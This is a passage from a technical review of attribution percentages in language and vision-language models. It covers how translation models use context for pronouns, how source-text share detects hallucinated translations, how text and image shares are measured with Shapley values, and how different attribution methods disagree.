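| Input erasure | about 25% to 45% | about 2% to 8% |

TowerInstruct had the highest percentage for the context as a whole, but it and EuroLLM, the two best translators of the five, had the lowest percentages for the antecedent. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that developers should explicitly train translation models to focus on the relevant context. They also found no striking differences or clear patterns among the five models, and suggest this may be because the models have similar designs.

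If attribution were spread evenly across tokens, two context sentences would receive between 67% and 80% of it, depending on how much of the current translation comes before the pronoun. The actual percentages were far lower, so the average context token received less attribution than the average token elsewhere in the input. This isn't necessarily a fault, since most context words have nothing to do with the pronoun. Labels and special tokens may also have received some of the attribution.

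The antecedent's percentages, however, are close to what an even spread across tokens would give. With 8.5 tokens per sentence and one antecedent token in each language, its length baseline would be about 4%, or somewhat less if we count the labels. Differences of one or two percentage points between models are therefore hard to interpret without the token counts.

### What happened when the context changed

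The same study tested how the context affected pronouns in translations that the models wrote themselves. These are the French results for the five models in the attribution analysis, with the percentage of examples in which the model wrote the expected pronoun:

| Model | No context | Correct context | Structurally perturbed context | Random context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 34.0% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
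| ALMA 7B | 14.7% | 29.7% | 22.7% | 2.4% |
| TowerBase 7B | 14.7% | 36.3% | 26.7% | 9.8% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 35.9% | 39.5% | 29.3% | 4.0% |
| EuroLLM-9B-Inst | 34.2% | 36.7% | 25.4% | 0.7% |

The two models with the lowest antecedent percentages gained the least from the correct context. TowerInstruct gained 3.6 points and EuroLLM 2.5, while the others gained 15 to 22. In German, TowerInstruct gained 0.8 points, compared with 8.5 to 16.4 for the other three 7-billion-parameter models.

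But some of the extra pronouns behind the large gains may have come from better translation in general rather than from use of the antecedent. Llama 2, ALMA and TowerBase translated poorly without context, and earlier sentences with their translations also serve as worked examples of the task. Scores from COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations, support this explanation. With the correct context, Llama 2's French score rose from 38.0 to 46.1, while TowerInstruct's fell from 56.6 to 55.1.

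With perturbed context, however, TowerInstruct and EuroLLM lost 10.2 and 11.3 points compared with the correct context, the largest losses of the five models, and scored lower than with no context at all. Their scores wouldn't have dropped like this if they had ignored the context. A small antecedent percentage therefore doesn't mean that the context has little influence on the pronoun.

Random context was so disruptive in French that we can learn little from it about antecedents. Its effect on ordinary translation varied widely between models. On German TED talks, replacing the correct context with random tokens lowered Llama 2's chrF score, which measures overlap in short character sequences, from 52.2 to 12.1. EuroLLM's score fell only from 60.4 to 58.8. Mohammed and Niculae suggest that such robustness may reflect a failure to use context properly. It could also be a strength, because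 a good translator should ignore text that makes no sense.

Mohammed and Niculae's main finding was that the language models translated better overall but did no better on pronouns. With the correct context, their encoder-decoder baseline wrote the expected French pronoun in 65.0% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% for each of the nine language models. They describe the language models as performing at or below chance. However, the models write their own translations rather than choosing between two pronouns, so they can rephrase the sentence, and the test doesn't count a correct pronoun in an unexpected position.

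The contrastive test avoids that problem, but its French results are strange. With two options, a model that ignores the antecedent should get about 50% right if the examples are balanced. With the correct context, ALMA 7B got 10.6% and EuroLLM 13.2%, while Llama 2 7B got 68.2%, down from 90.0% without any context. These scores could arise if the examples contained more of one pronoun than the other and each model had a fixed preference. Mohammed and Niculae also found the results surprising and consider generated translations a better way to tell models apart.

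### Do models need training that focuses on context?

Mohammed and Niculae note that TowerInstruct's training data already included some translation with context. They suspect that this general training isn't enough and that models need examples aimed at problems such as pronouns. Later studies suggest that targeted examples help, but that some newer models handle pronouns well without them.

In their 2026 study, Maka and colleagues gave four models five sentences of context in both languages and ran the contrastive test before making any changes to the models:

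| Model | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B, later release | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 84.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.9% | 91.5% |

The EuroLLM 9B model in the earlier study got 51.4% in German and 13.2% in French. The two studies used different model releases, prompts and selections of examples, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the model. But easier examples alone can't explain it either. The 2026 study included examples whose antecedent is in the current sentence (2,400 of the 12,000 in German and 5,986 of the 14,000 in French). Even if EuroLLM got all of those right, it must have got at least 85% of the other German examples and 93% of the other French ones right.

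Mohammed and Niculae also raised the concern that models may have seen the test sentences during training, because the developers of most of the models they tested hadn't disclosed the training data. And contrastive accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model would write the right pronoun itself. Still, these scores make it hard to argue that language models in general can't choose pronouns correctly without special training.

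Training with context makes little difference to overall translation quality. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on single sentences and the other on sentences with their preceding source text. Both had an average COMET score of 87.03 across six target languages. With context, some German translations were much better and others much worse. Choosing the better of the two translations for each sentence would have raised the German score from about 86.1 to 87.2, although picking the better of any two different translations raises the average somewhat.

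Li and colleagues then trained a single model to prefer the best of four translations, two written with context and two without. Its average COMET score rose to 88.06 with context and 87.99 without. The training improved translation almost equally in both conditions, so there is little sign that the model came to benefit more from context. But COMET, like BLEU, could easily miss an improvement in pronouns.

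Some models need training just to handle the longer input. Before training, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 83.94 on single sentences to 53.83 with context, a drop much like that of the sentence-level model of 2024. After training with context, it scored 87.10. Qwen3-8B scored about the same without context (86.39) as with it (86.43) before any training.

In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about pronouns. They tested whether models use context poorly because few training sentences require it. They trained models on film subtitles and replaced some of the randomly chosen examples with ones that needed context, keeping the total the same. The models included TowerBase 7B, which was also in the attribution analysis. They then checked whether the expected word appeared in the model's own translation.

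After training on the random subtitles, TowerBase chose the right gender in 63.6% of the German examples. Replacing some of the subtitles with German examples whose gender depended on context raised this to 71.2%. The same change for Spanish raised accuracy from 47.9% to 69.4%. But the extra German gender examples improved the choice between formal and informal "you" in German by only 0.6 points, and extra gender examples in Spanish, French or Russian raised German gender accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.5 points. Maka and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

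They also tried to find useful training examples without labelling particular problems. They compared the probability of every word in a training translation with and without context, which is essentially CXMI computed word by word. They then trained a model further on the examples in which context helped a single word most. In NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model with 600 million parameters, this raised gender accuracy by an average of 1.9 points, and raised accuracy by 5.8 points on sentences such as "I did", where many languages need the main verb from an earlier sentence. The average BLEU score fell by 0.5, so the model became slightly worse at matching human translations overall.

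These experiments change what a model learns from, but they don't directly teach it to focus on the antecedent. In 2026, Maka and colleagues came closer by training individual attention heads in EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to the relevant words, using 13,640 examples of German gender. They left the rest of the model almost unchanged. In the most successful case, the head learned to attend more to the German antecedent when the model was about to write the pronoun. ContraPro accuracy rose 2.7 points from 83.1%, while BLEU hardly changed (21.41 before, 21.33 after).

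This supports Mohammed and Niculae's recommendation, although the gain is modest and comes from one small model. It doesn't show that a low antecedent percentage identifies the models that need such training. To test that, researchers would have to compute the percentage before and after training and check whether models with lower percentages gain more. Neither study by Maka and colleagues did this. An attention head can also attend strongly to relevant words without affecting accuracy.

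## What have similar shares shown about prompts, generated text and images?

Researchers have computed the same kind of ratio, usually under other names, for worked examples in a prompt, the source text of a translation, images and written reasoning. It is most useful as a warning sign. For example, a translation that gets an unusually small share of its attribution from the source text is often unrelated to that text. The ratio has been less useful for determining whether models that process both images and text rely mainly on the text. Published figures for the text's share range from about 36% to 97%, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers counted.

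### Worked examples in a prompt

Language models often translate better if the prompt contains a few sentences with their translations. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) prompted four models with five such examples, followed by a new sentence to translate. They divided the input into twelve parts: the original and translation in each example, the new sentence, and the translation so far. They added up the ALTI scores in each part and averaged the totals over all the tokens of the translation. Since ALTI scores sum to 1, each average is an attribution percentage with the whole input as its denominator.

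The models were Llama 2 7B, TowerBase, TowerInstruct and Tower-Mono. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on 20 billion tokens, a third of them from sentences paired with their translations. Tower-Mono had the same amount of further training but no paired sentences. The analysis covered more than 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian.

In every model, the source side of an example received a larger share than its translation. Earlier examples also tended to receive more than later ones. In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first example had the largest share in over 95% of the inputs, compared with the 20% we would expect if order made no difference. Zaranis and colleagues shuffled the examples, so the first one wasn't usually the most relevant.

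TowerBase and TowerInstruct relied less on the examples and favoured the first one somewhat less often. Tower-Mono behaved like Llama 2, so these changes probably came from training on paired sentences rather than from extra training alone. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that a model trained on paired sentences no longer needs the examples to identify the task.

Some of the advantage of early examples may come from the way ALTI adds up routes through the model. In a decoder-only model, information flows only forwards, so later vectors already contain some of the earlier tokens. Take five positions and two layers, and suppose that each position draws equally on itself and all the positions before it. After the first layer, the vector at position 1 is entirely token 1, the vector at position 2 is half token 1, the next is a third token 1, and so on. In the second layer, position 5 takes 20%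 from each vector, so the share of token 1 is

20% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 45.7%

The other four tokens get 25.7%, 15.7%, 9.0% and 4.0%. The shares fall steeply with position, although no layer favours early positions. Real layers keep more of each vector at its own position, which weakens the effect, but it can build up over the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

The same arithmetic tends to give the source side of each example a larger share, because it comes before the translation. For English to German, the shares in TowerBase ranked as position alone would predict: source 1, translation 1, source 2, translation 2 and so on. For German to English, however, every example's source ranked above every example's translation, which position can't explain. This may be partly because the German sources are longer, since Llama 2 usually splits German text into more tokens than English.

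Two further experiments show that content matters too. In one, Zaranis and colleagues put an instruction to translate at the very start of the prompt, and it received a much smaller share than the examples did. However, it was also much shorter than most of the other parts, so it would have received little even if attribution were spread evenly. In the other, they replaced the last example with the new sentence and its translation, so the model only had to copy the answer. This greatly reduced the first example's advantage in TowerBase and TowerInstruct. In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first example still ranked highest far more often than chance, but the ordering of the other examples almost disappeared.

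### The source text and the translation so far

Without worked examples, the input to a translation model has only two parts, the source sentence and the translation so far. Voita and colleagues divided each prediction between these parts using a form of relevance propagation that passes down only positive contributions. They had also tried weighting positive and negative contributions equally, but rejected this because the resulting patterns didn't seem reasonable. This is a weak reason for choosing a method, since a model's real behaviour may not look reasonable either.

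The source's share falls as the translation grows, so the researchers compared only sentence pairs with the same source length and the same translation length, typically 20 and 23 tokens. Each figure is an average over 1,000 pairs. They trained English–French models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. Models with more training data generally relied more on the source.

The source also had a larger share when the model continued its own translation than when it continued a human one. Voita and colleagues suggest that a model's own translations are simpler and follow the source more closely. Percentages computed by force-decoding a human translation may therefore differ from those in ordinary use, even for the same model and source sentence.

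Voita and colleagues then gave the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its translation so far. The source's share dropped at every position, even after a single unrelated token. The drop was smallest in a model given minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model produces. Ordinary training shows the model only correct beginnings, and they argue that this makes it rely too much on what it has already written.

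### Detecting hallucinated translations

Translation researchers call fluent output that has little to do with the source a hallucination. The experiment with unrelated beginnings suggested that a low source share might be a sign of such output. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* found the same with ALTI+ after inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the translation so far. When this ruined a previously acceptable translation, the model made little use of the source. But in both studies the researchers caused the failures by altering the translation.

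In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on hallucinations that a German–English model had produced without any tampering. They used 3,415 translations that professionals had already labelled, including 323 hallucinations. For each token in a translation, they added up the ALTI+ scores of all the source tokens, then averaged these sums over the translation. They treated a lower average as a stronger sign of hallucination.

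They compared the source share with several other detectors, including log probability and LaBSE. Log probability is the average log probability the model gave its own translation. LaBSE is a separate model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, even across languages. The AUC in the table is the probability, in percent, that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

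| Detector | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share | 98.7 | 67.4% | 84.9 | 12.5% |
| Log probability | 93.5 | 31.0% | 83.0 | 13.9% |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 70.3% | 91.7 | 25.9% |

The source share was excellent at finding fully detached translations, in which nothing comes from the source. For hallucinations in general, its precision was barely better than flagging every translation, 9.5% of which were hallucinations. Dale and colleagues suggest this may be because the share is averaged over the words of a translation. If four words out of twenty have a source share of 20% and the rest have 60%, the average is still 52%, which may be normal for the model.

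The dataset also contained only translations that at least one of ten earlier methods had marked as suspicious. Hallucinations are much rarer among ordinary translations, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would probably be false.

Dale and colleagues also used the share to choose better translations. They had the model produce ten alternatives for each sentence, with random parts of the network switched off, and picked the one with the highest source share. In a test on 200 sentences, human judges rated 49% of the chosen translations correct, compared with 20% of the originals. When LaBSE was used to choose instead, they rated 56% correct.

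Hallucinations don't always have a low source share, however. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) made an English–Chinese model hallucinate by misspelling words in the source, changing their capitalization or inserting a random token. They collected 2,200 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations and measured the source's share with the same form of relevance propagation as Voita and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations.

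In these hallucinations, the attribution was concentrated on fewer source tokens than in normal translations. It also hardly changed from one output word to the next, whereas a normal translation draws on different source words as it goes along. Most of the attribution can therefore go to the source even when the model isn't translating it. Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a hallucination detector, which also worked on hallucinations from unaltered sentences.

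The share can also be calculated for each source token, to measure how much the model used it in the translation. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations and omissions, includes a score that averages this share over the source. If many source tokens contributed nothing to the translation, the model has probably left something out.

#### Copying from the prompt

Large language models can also hallucinate by copying from the examples in their prompts. Zaranis and colleagues describe a case in which TowerBase was asked to translate a German sentence about bicycle tyres. Instead, it copied the first example's translation word for word, beginning "There are also two beautiful parks nearby". The sentence about tyres received only about a quarter as much attribution as the German side of that example.

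Llama 2 translated the same sentence more or less correctly, beginning with "There are also". The first example's translation starts with the same words, which may have led TowerBase to copy it. As TowerBase wrote, the first example's share rose steeply, while the share of the sentence it was supposed to translate fell.

To see how general this was, Zaranis and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3 70B, label the fully detached translations. They then measured how well a low source share identified them:

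| Model | Direction | Hallucinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerBase | German to English | 11 | 97.3 |
| TowerBase | English to Russian | 10 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2 | English to Russian | 23 | 52.3 |

The source share detected hallucinations well in TowerBase, whose hallucinations were usually copies of examples. It did no better than guessing in Llama 2, where most hallucinations weren't copies. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few cases. With only 11 hallucinations, ranking one badly could lower the AUC by up to nine points.

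### Images and text

A vision-language model receives an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small area called a patch. Most studies of how much such models rely on the image versus the text use Shapley values, a method from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that part to the input, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

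Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a green banana and asks what colour it is. The model's score for "green" is 0.1 with neither image nor question, 0.2 with the question alone, 0.3 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The image raises the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The question raises it by 0.1 or 0.6, for a value of 0.35. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.8, whereas the drops from deleting each input separately generally would not. The image's share is 0.45/0.8, or about 56%.

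With dozens of tokens, there are too many orders to try them all, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, did this for every text token and image patch. They took absolute values because they wanted to know whether a model used a token at all, then divided the text's total by the combined total for text and image. They also cut each image into about as many patches as the text had tokens, usually 16, so that neither text nor image would get a larger share just by having more parts.

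One study tested six models on captions that either fitted an image or contained a small mistake. The share assigned to text averaged 50.7% in CLIP, 41.9% in LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% in four versions of ALBEF. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or images, and these results suggest that the answer varies between models. It can also vary within a single model, as LXMERT's text share was 35.5% when photographs were paired with their own captions but 62.8% when they were paired with captions from other photographs.

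The models in that study score a caption or choose an answer, whereas newer ones write text. For Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, the same researchers extended the measure to four models with 7 billion parameters each. On VQA, a set of questions about photographs, the newer models had much higher text shares than the older ones:

| Model | Type | Text's share on VQA |
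|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | Older | 51.5% |
| ALBEF, trained for VQA | Older | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Newer | 85% |
| BakLLaVA | Newer | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | Newer | 89% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Newer | 97% |

Some of the difference may come from the prompts. The newer models also receive instructions, which can affect the form of the answer without helping the model identify what is in the picture. The figures for the newer models are based on 100 questions each.

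The image mattered more when the newer models explained their answers than when they gave them. The text's share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations, and it fell furthest when the model reasoned before answering. But the order of the calculation could account for part of this. For each output token, Parcalabescu and Frank divided the signed scores by the sum of their absolute values, then averaged the results over the output before taking absolute values. An input token with +0.1 for one output token and −0.1 for the next therefore counts as unused. Explanations are longer than answers, so scores have more chances to cancel. If cancellation affected the text more than the image, it would raise the image's share.

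#### Do newer studies agree that text dominates?

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which applies Shapley values to questions about videos, concludes from earlier work that models are commonly biased toward language. How strong this bias looks depends on whether we compare totals or averages per token. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *When Language Overrules*, although they measured attention rather than attribution. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens received 54.4% of all the attention to the input, but the average text token received 33 times as much as the average image token, because there were far more image tokens.

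The ratio per token can also change without any new information. Wu and colleagues took a model that answers questions about networks and repeated the tokens describing the network ten times. Before the repetition, the average text token received 0.2 times as much attention as the average network token. Afterwards, it received 1.35 times as much, so the model now seemed to favour the text over the network.

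The image could still matter when attention to text was high. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B by the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token. In the fifth of questions with the highest ratio, removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%. In the fifth with the lowest ratio, removing it raised accuracy from 15% to 20%. They describe their ratios as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures of importance.

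Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues object in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) that absolute shares don't show the direction of each contribution. If a model is asked the colour of a green banana in an image, the question may move its prediction towards "yellow", the usual answer, while the image moves it towards "green". They measure direction relative to the answer the model gives without the image. A token has a positive Shapley value if it moves the prediction towards that answer and a negative value if it moves the prediction away. They average the values separately over text and image tokens, then combine the two averages into a score for each prediction.

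They tested nine models on images that contradict common sense. Of the tenth of predictions with the lowest scores, 96% were correct, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest. The AUC for detecting errors was 83.5. The benchmark makes errors easier to detect because the score measures closeness to the text-only answer, and the questions are designed so that this answer tends to be wrong. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the AUC for one of the models was only about 64. Still, adding the score to the training objective raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across eight models, so the score appears to capture something that affects their answers.

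Shares are also harder to assign when a model needs the image and the question together. In the banana example, the image alone adds 0.2, the question alone adds 0.1, and another 0.5 appears only when both are present. Ordinary Shapley values split this joint effect equally, which gives the image 56% and the question 44%. Those shares are correct, but they don't show that most of the effect requires both inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) takes the absolute values of all three effects and reports the joint effect as a separate share, which gives 25% for the image, 12.5% for the question and 62.5% for the combination.

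### Supplied documents and written reasoning

Many systems look up documents and put them into the prompt before the model answers a question. A share for each sentence of those documents could serve as a citation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) scores sentences by learning which attention heads to rely on. In one example, a model reads an American football game report and has to find a particular kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

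Their method first removes random parts of the context in a set of training examples and records how the probability of each answer changes. It then learns a coefficient for each head, so that weighted attention predicts these changes:

score of a sentence = sum over heads of (coefficient of the head) × (average attention from the answer to the sentence)

After that, the method can score the sentences behind a new answer without further removals. It performed about as well as methods that make many removals for every answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to cut less important passages from the context, which improved the models' answers on a question-answering benchmark.

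They test the sums as well as the individual scores. If one set of sentences has a higher total than another, removing it should lower the answer's probability more. This is close to what the numerator of an attribution percentage is supposed to mean. But one of their two main tests checks only whether the sums rank the removals correctly by effect, and the other covers only the highest-scoring sentences. Either test could give a good result even if a sentence with 40% of the total didn't have twice the effect of one with 20%.

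The same method can score the sentences a model writes while reasoning, to find which ones led to its final answer. The total then covers only the reasoning, so the question and any documents have no share. If the last sentence of the reasoning states the answer, it may get most of the total, even though the information came from an earlier document.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows such indirect routes in models that reason about images, from the answer through the reasoning and back to the image and the prompt. A separate step corrects the balance between image and text. It masks the image, the text and both together, and measures how much the log probability of the output drops each time. From these drops it calculates a Shapley value for the image and one for the text, which together determine the image's share. Suppose the image tokens have a total score of 80 and the text tokens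 20, but masking gives the image a share of only 40%. The method then divides every image score by six, which reduces the image total to 13.3 out of 33.3 and keeps the image tokens in the same order.

### Which of these shares are comparable?

The studies that divide up a whole input differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| Study | Subset | Denominator | Negative scores | Several output tokens |
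|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaranis and colleagues | One part of the prompt | Prompt and translation so far | None arise | Averaged |
| Voita and colleagues | Source sentence | Source and translation so far | Only positive contributions passed down | Reported by position |
| Dale and colleagues | Source sentence | Source and translation so far | None arise | Averaged |
| Parcalabescu and Frank, older models | Text | Text and image | Absolute values | One prediction only |
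| Parcalabescu and Frank, newer models | Text | Text and image | Absolute values after averaging | Averaged with signs |
| *Which Modality Decides?* | Image, text or joint effect | All three | Absolute values | One prediction only |
| *Tracing the Evidence* | Image | Image and text | Signs kept | Whole output at once |

Shares are safest to compare between inputs to one model, scored with the same method and divided into parts in the same way, which is how Dale and colleagues used the source share. Even then, a cut-off for suspicious translations may not work for another language. Zaranis and colleagues found higher source shares for German to English than for English to German, in line with earlier results for encoder-decoder models, so a share that is normal in one direction could be a warning sign in the other.

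Comparing models is harder. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do not rank their nine models by average score, because the scale depends on each model's text-only answers. Instead, they compare correct and incorrect predictions within each model. Two models may also split the same image into different numbers of tokens, which changes any figure calculated per token.

A different denominator is sometimes easy to correct for, as with attention sinks. If worked examples receive 50% of the total, the source 30% and the translation so far 20%, the source has 60% of what the last two receive together. That figure is on the same scale as one from a study without examples. But we can't use it to infer what the model would do without them, because removing the examples would change the scores.

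## Do different attribution methods give the same percentage?

Different methods often give different percentages for the same prediction. When Arras and colleagues applied five methods to the same Llama 3.2 1B predictions, the average share given to the word that should have mattered most ranged from 15% to 39%, depending on the method. The method that gave this word the largest share also differed between Llama and GPT-2.

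### A percentage with a known target

A model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are", not "is", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the closer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Arras and colleagues built their test from almost 30,000 Wikipedia sentences of this kind, each with one to four such misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. About 28,600 were suitable for GPT-2 and about as many for Llama. Parsing software identified the subject, which was usually a single token.

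For each sentence, they computed contrastive scores for the verb form the model preferred, with the other form as the foil. They calculated the subject's positive share, an attribution percentage they call relevance mass accuracy. The measure comes from research on images. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used it to find how much of the attribution fell on the object a question was about, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. In both cases the researchers know in advance which part of the input should matter, so they judge an explanation to be better when the percentage is higher.

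| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 34.2% | 40.2% | 28.8% | 26.6% |
| LRP | 36.7% | 40.7% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| AttnLRP | 31.8% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Gradient norm | 25.5% | 26.5% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Gradient × input | 15.2% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Random scores | 15.1% | 15.1% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

In both GPT-2 models, LRP assigned the subject the largest share, and ALTI-Logit assigned it the second largest, which was only slightly smaller. In both Llama models, AttnLRP assigned it the largest share, by about ten percentage points.

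The choice of method can change whether GPT-2 small or Llama 3.2 1B seems to rely more on the subject. Dividing each percentage by the percentage for random scores adjusts for the models' different tokenization. With LRP, the ratio is 2.4 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Llama, so GPT-2 seems to rely on the subject more. With AttnLRP, the ratios are 2.1 and 3.0, so Llama seems to rely on it more. With ALTI-Logit, both ratios are 2.3.

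Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ between model families, since most of the models' components are similar. The begin-of-text token may partly explain ALTI-Logit's lower percentages in Llama, because it received high scores there and GPT-2's input normally has no such token. But that doesn't explain why LRP's percentage falls while AttnLRP's rises. These two methods differ in whether they trace attention weights back to the tokens, so the cause may be how the two families compute those weights.

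A method can also be better at picking out the subject without giving it a larger share. Arras and colleagues measured how well methods pick out the subject with the mean reciprocal rank, the average over sentences of a value that is 1 if the subject has the highest score, 1/2 if the second highest, 1/3 if the third, and so on. In GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 and LRP 0.71, although LRP gave the subject a slightly larger percentage.

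### Does the test measure faithfulness or grammar?

The result of a test like this depends on which word is marked as correct. Ferrando and colleagues used an earlier version that marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. In "The guard says that the keys to the cabinet", they would have marked "guard", so a method that pointed to "keys" would have scored lower even though "keys" is the subject of the verb being predicted. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 and say the annotation error explains the difference, although they also removed some unsuitable sentences.

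Even with correct annotation, a more basic objection remains, and it also applies to Yin and Neubig's grammar test. The test measures agreement with grammar as well as faithfulness. A faithful method will do badly if the model used something other than the subject, and a program that ignored the model and just ran the parser would score 100%.

Models can use evidence other than the subject noun to choose the verb. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" alone shows that the verb should be plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two other sets of test sentences because many of them had a similar clue, such as "many" or "most", before the subject.

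One reply is that Arras and colleagues included only sentences for which the model ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one, which GPT-2 small did in 91.9% of cases and Llama 3.2 1B in 95.4%. This excludes the clearest cases where a model failed to use the subject, and the misleading nouns make it hard to choose the correct form by matching the verb to the nearest noun.

However, the filter doesn't exclude lucky guesses. The correct verb was plural in 67% of the sentences. Suppose a model used the subject in some sentences, always correctly, and wrote the plural form in all the others. To get 91.9% right, it would have to use the subject in about 75% of the sentences, and about 18% of its correct answers would be guesses. The filter also doesn't exclude sentences in which the model relied on a word like "these", which can give the right answer every time.

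A better defence is that the methods get information about grammar only through the model. AttnLRP gives the subject 39% in Llama, while random scores give it 13%. Most of that difference probably comes from something the model computed, although a method could also gain by favouring the positions where subjects tend to appear. A high percentage is therefore reasonably good evidence for a method, but a low one is ambiguous.

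The 2020 image test gives more control over what the model uses. It pairs computer-generated pictures of simple objects on a plain grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" To check that the model used the object each question is about, Arras and colleagues repeated the test using only questions about colour, which the model can't answer without using that object. The percentages for the three best methods rose by at most two points, which suggests that the model had already been using the right object.

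Even there, the percentage also depended on the model's certainty and the object's size. LRP gave the object 85% when the model was right, and 90% when it was also almost certain of its answer. With plain gradients, the figure rose from 49% to 82% for larger objects. That increase is too big to be explained mainly by larger objects getting more attribution by chance.

Different versions of one method can also disagree as much as different methods do. Integrated gradients gave the object 71% with an average colour as the baseline image, but only 27% with a black image. The researchers chose the better version by checking it against the known answer, which isn't possible when we don't know what the model used.

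### Disagreement in other studies

The problem extends beyond verbs. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them often saw methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For a classifier of news articles, they took each method's 11 highest-scoring words. In most comparisons between two methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. This criterion is strict, since two lists can contain the same words in a different order, but the methods also disagreed severely on looser measures.

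Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that raw scores can't be compared across methods. Attribution percentages only partly solve this problem, because they put the scores on a common scale but are still shares of different totals. Percentages can also differ when two methods rank the inputs in the same order. For example, if one method gives three words scores of 6, 3 and 1 and another gives them 4, 3.5 and 2.5, the first word gets 60% from one method and 40% from the other.

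Some disagreement comes from small differences in where the scores fall. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, looked at phrases of an article and a noun. In 1,951 phrases where a plain gradient method selected the noun, gradient × input selected the article 899 times. Two methods could give "bat" very different percentages and still give "a bat" similar ones, so a study of antecedents could report percentages for both the noun and the whole phrase.

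Most of the improvement from using phrases, however, was due to chance, because two methods are more likely to pick the same phrase than the same word. On a scale where 0.5 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the methods in that study averaged 0.61 for single tokens and 0.69 for phrases. But when the researchers compared each method's scores with a shuffled copy of them, agreement still averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases.

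#### Comparisons on larger models

Admoni and colleagues had Llama 3 models answer questions and write five explanations of each answer. They ranked the explanations by how closely the input words that influenced each one matched those that influenced the answer. They made one ranking with integrated gradients and another with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of many random changes to the input. Over 10,880 questions, the two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two unrelated rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, though the researchers call this moderate agreement. Training models to score better with one method mostly did not improve their scores with the others.

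In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that some tests used to compare methods keep each input word with a probability equal to its score, so a method with high scores overall keeps more words and can look better just for that reason. To correct for this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. On Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the prediction.

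The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it also changes the percentages. Two words with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have shares of 67% and 33%. If we square the scores, the shares become 80% and 20%. Doing well on the corrected test is therefore only weak evidence that the original percentages were right.

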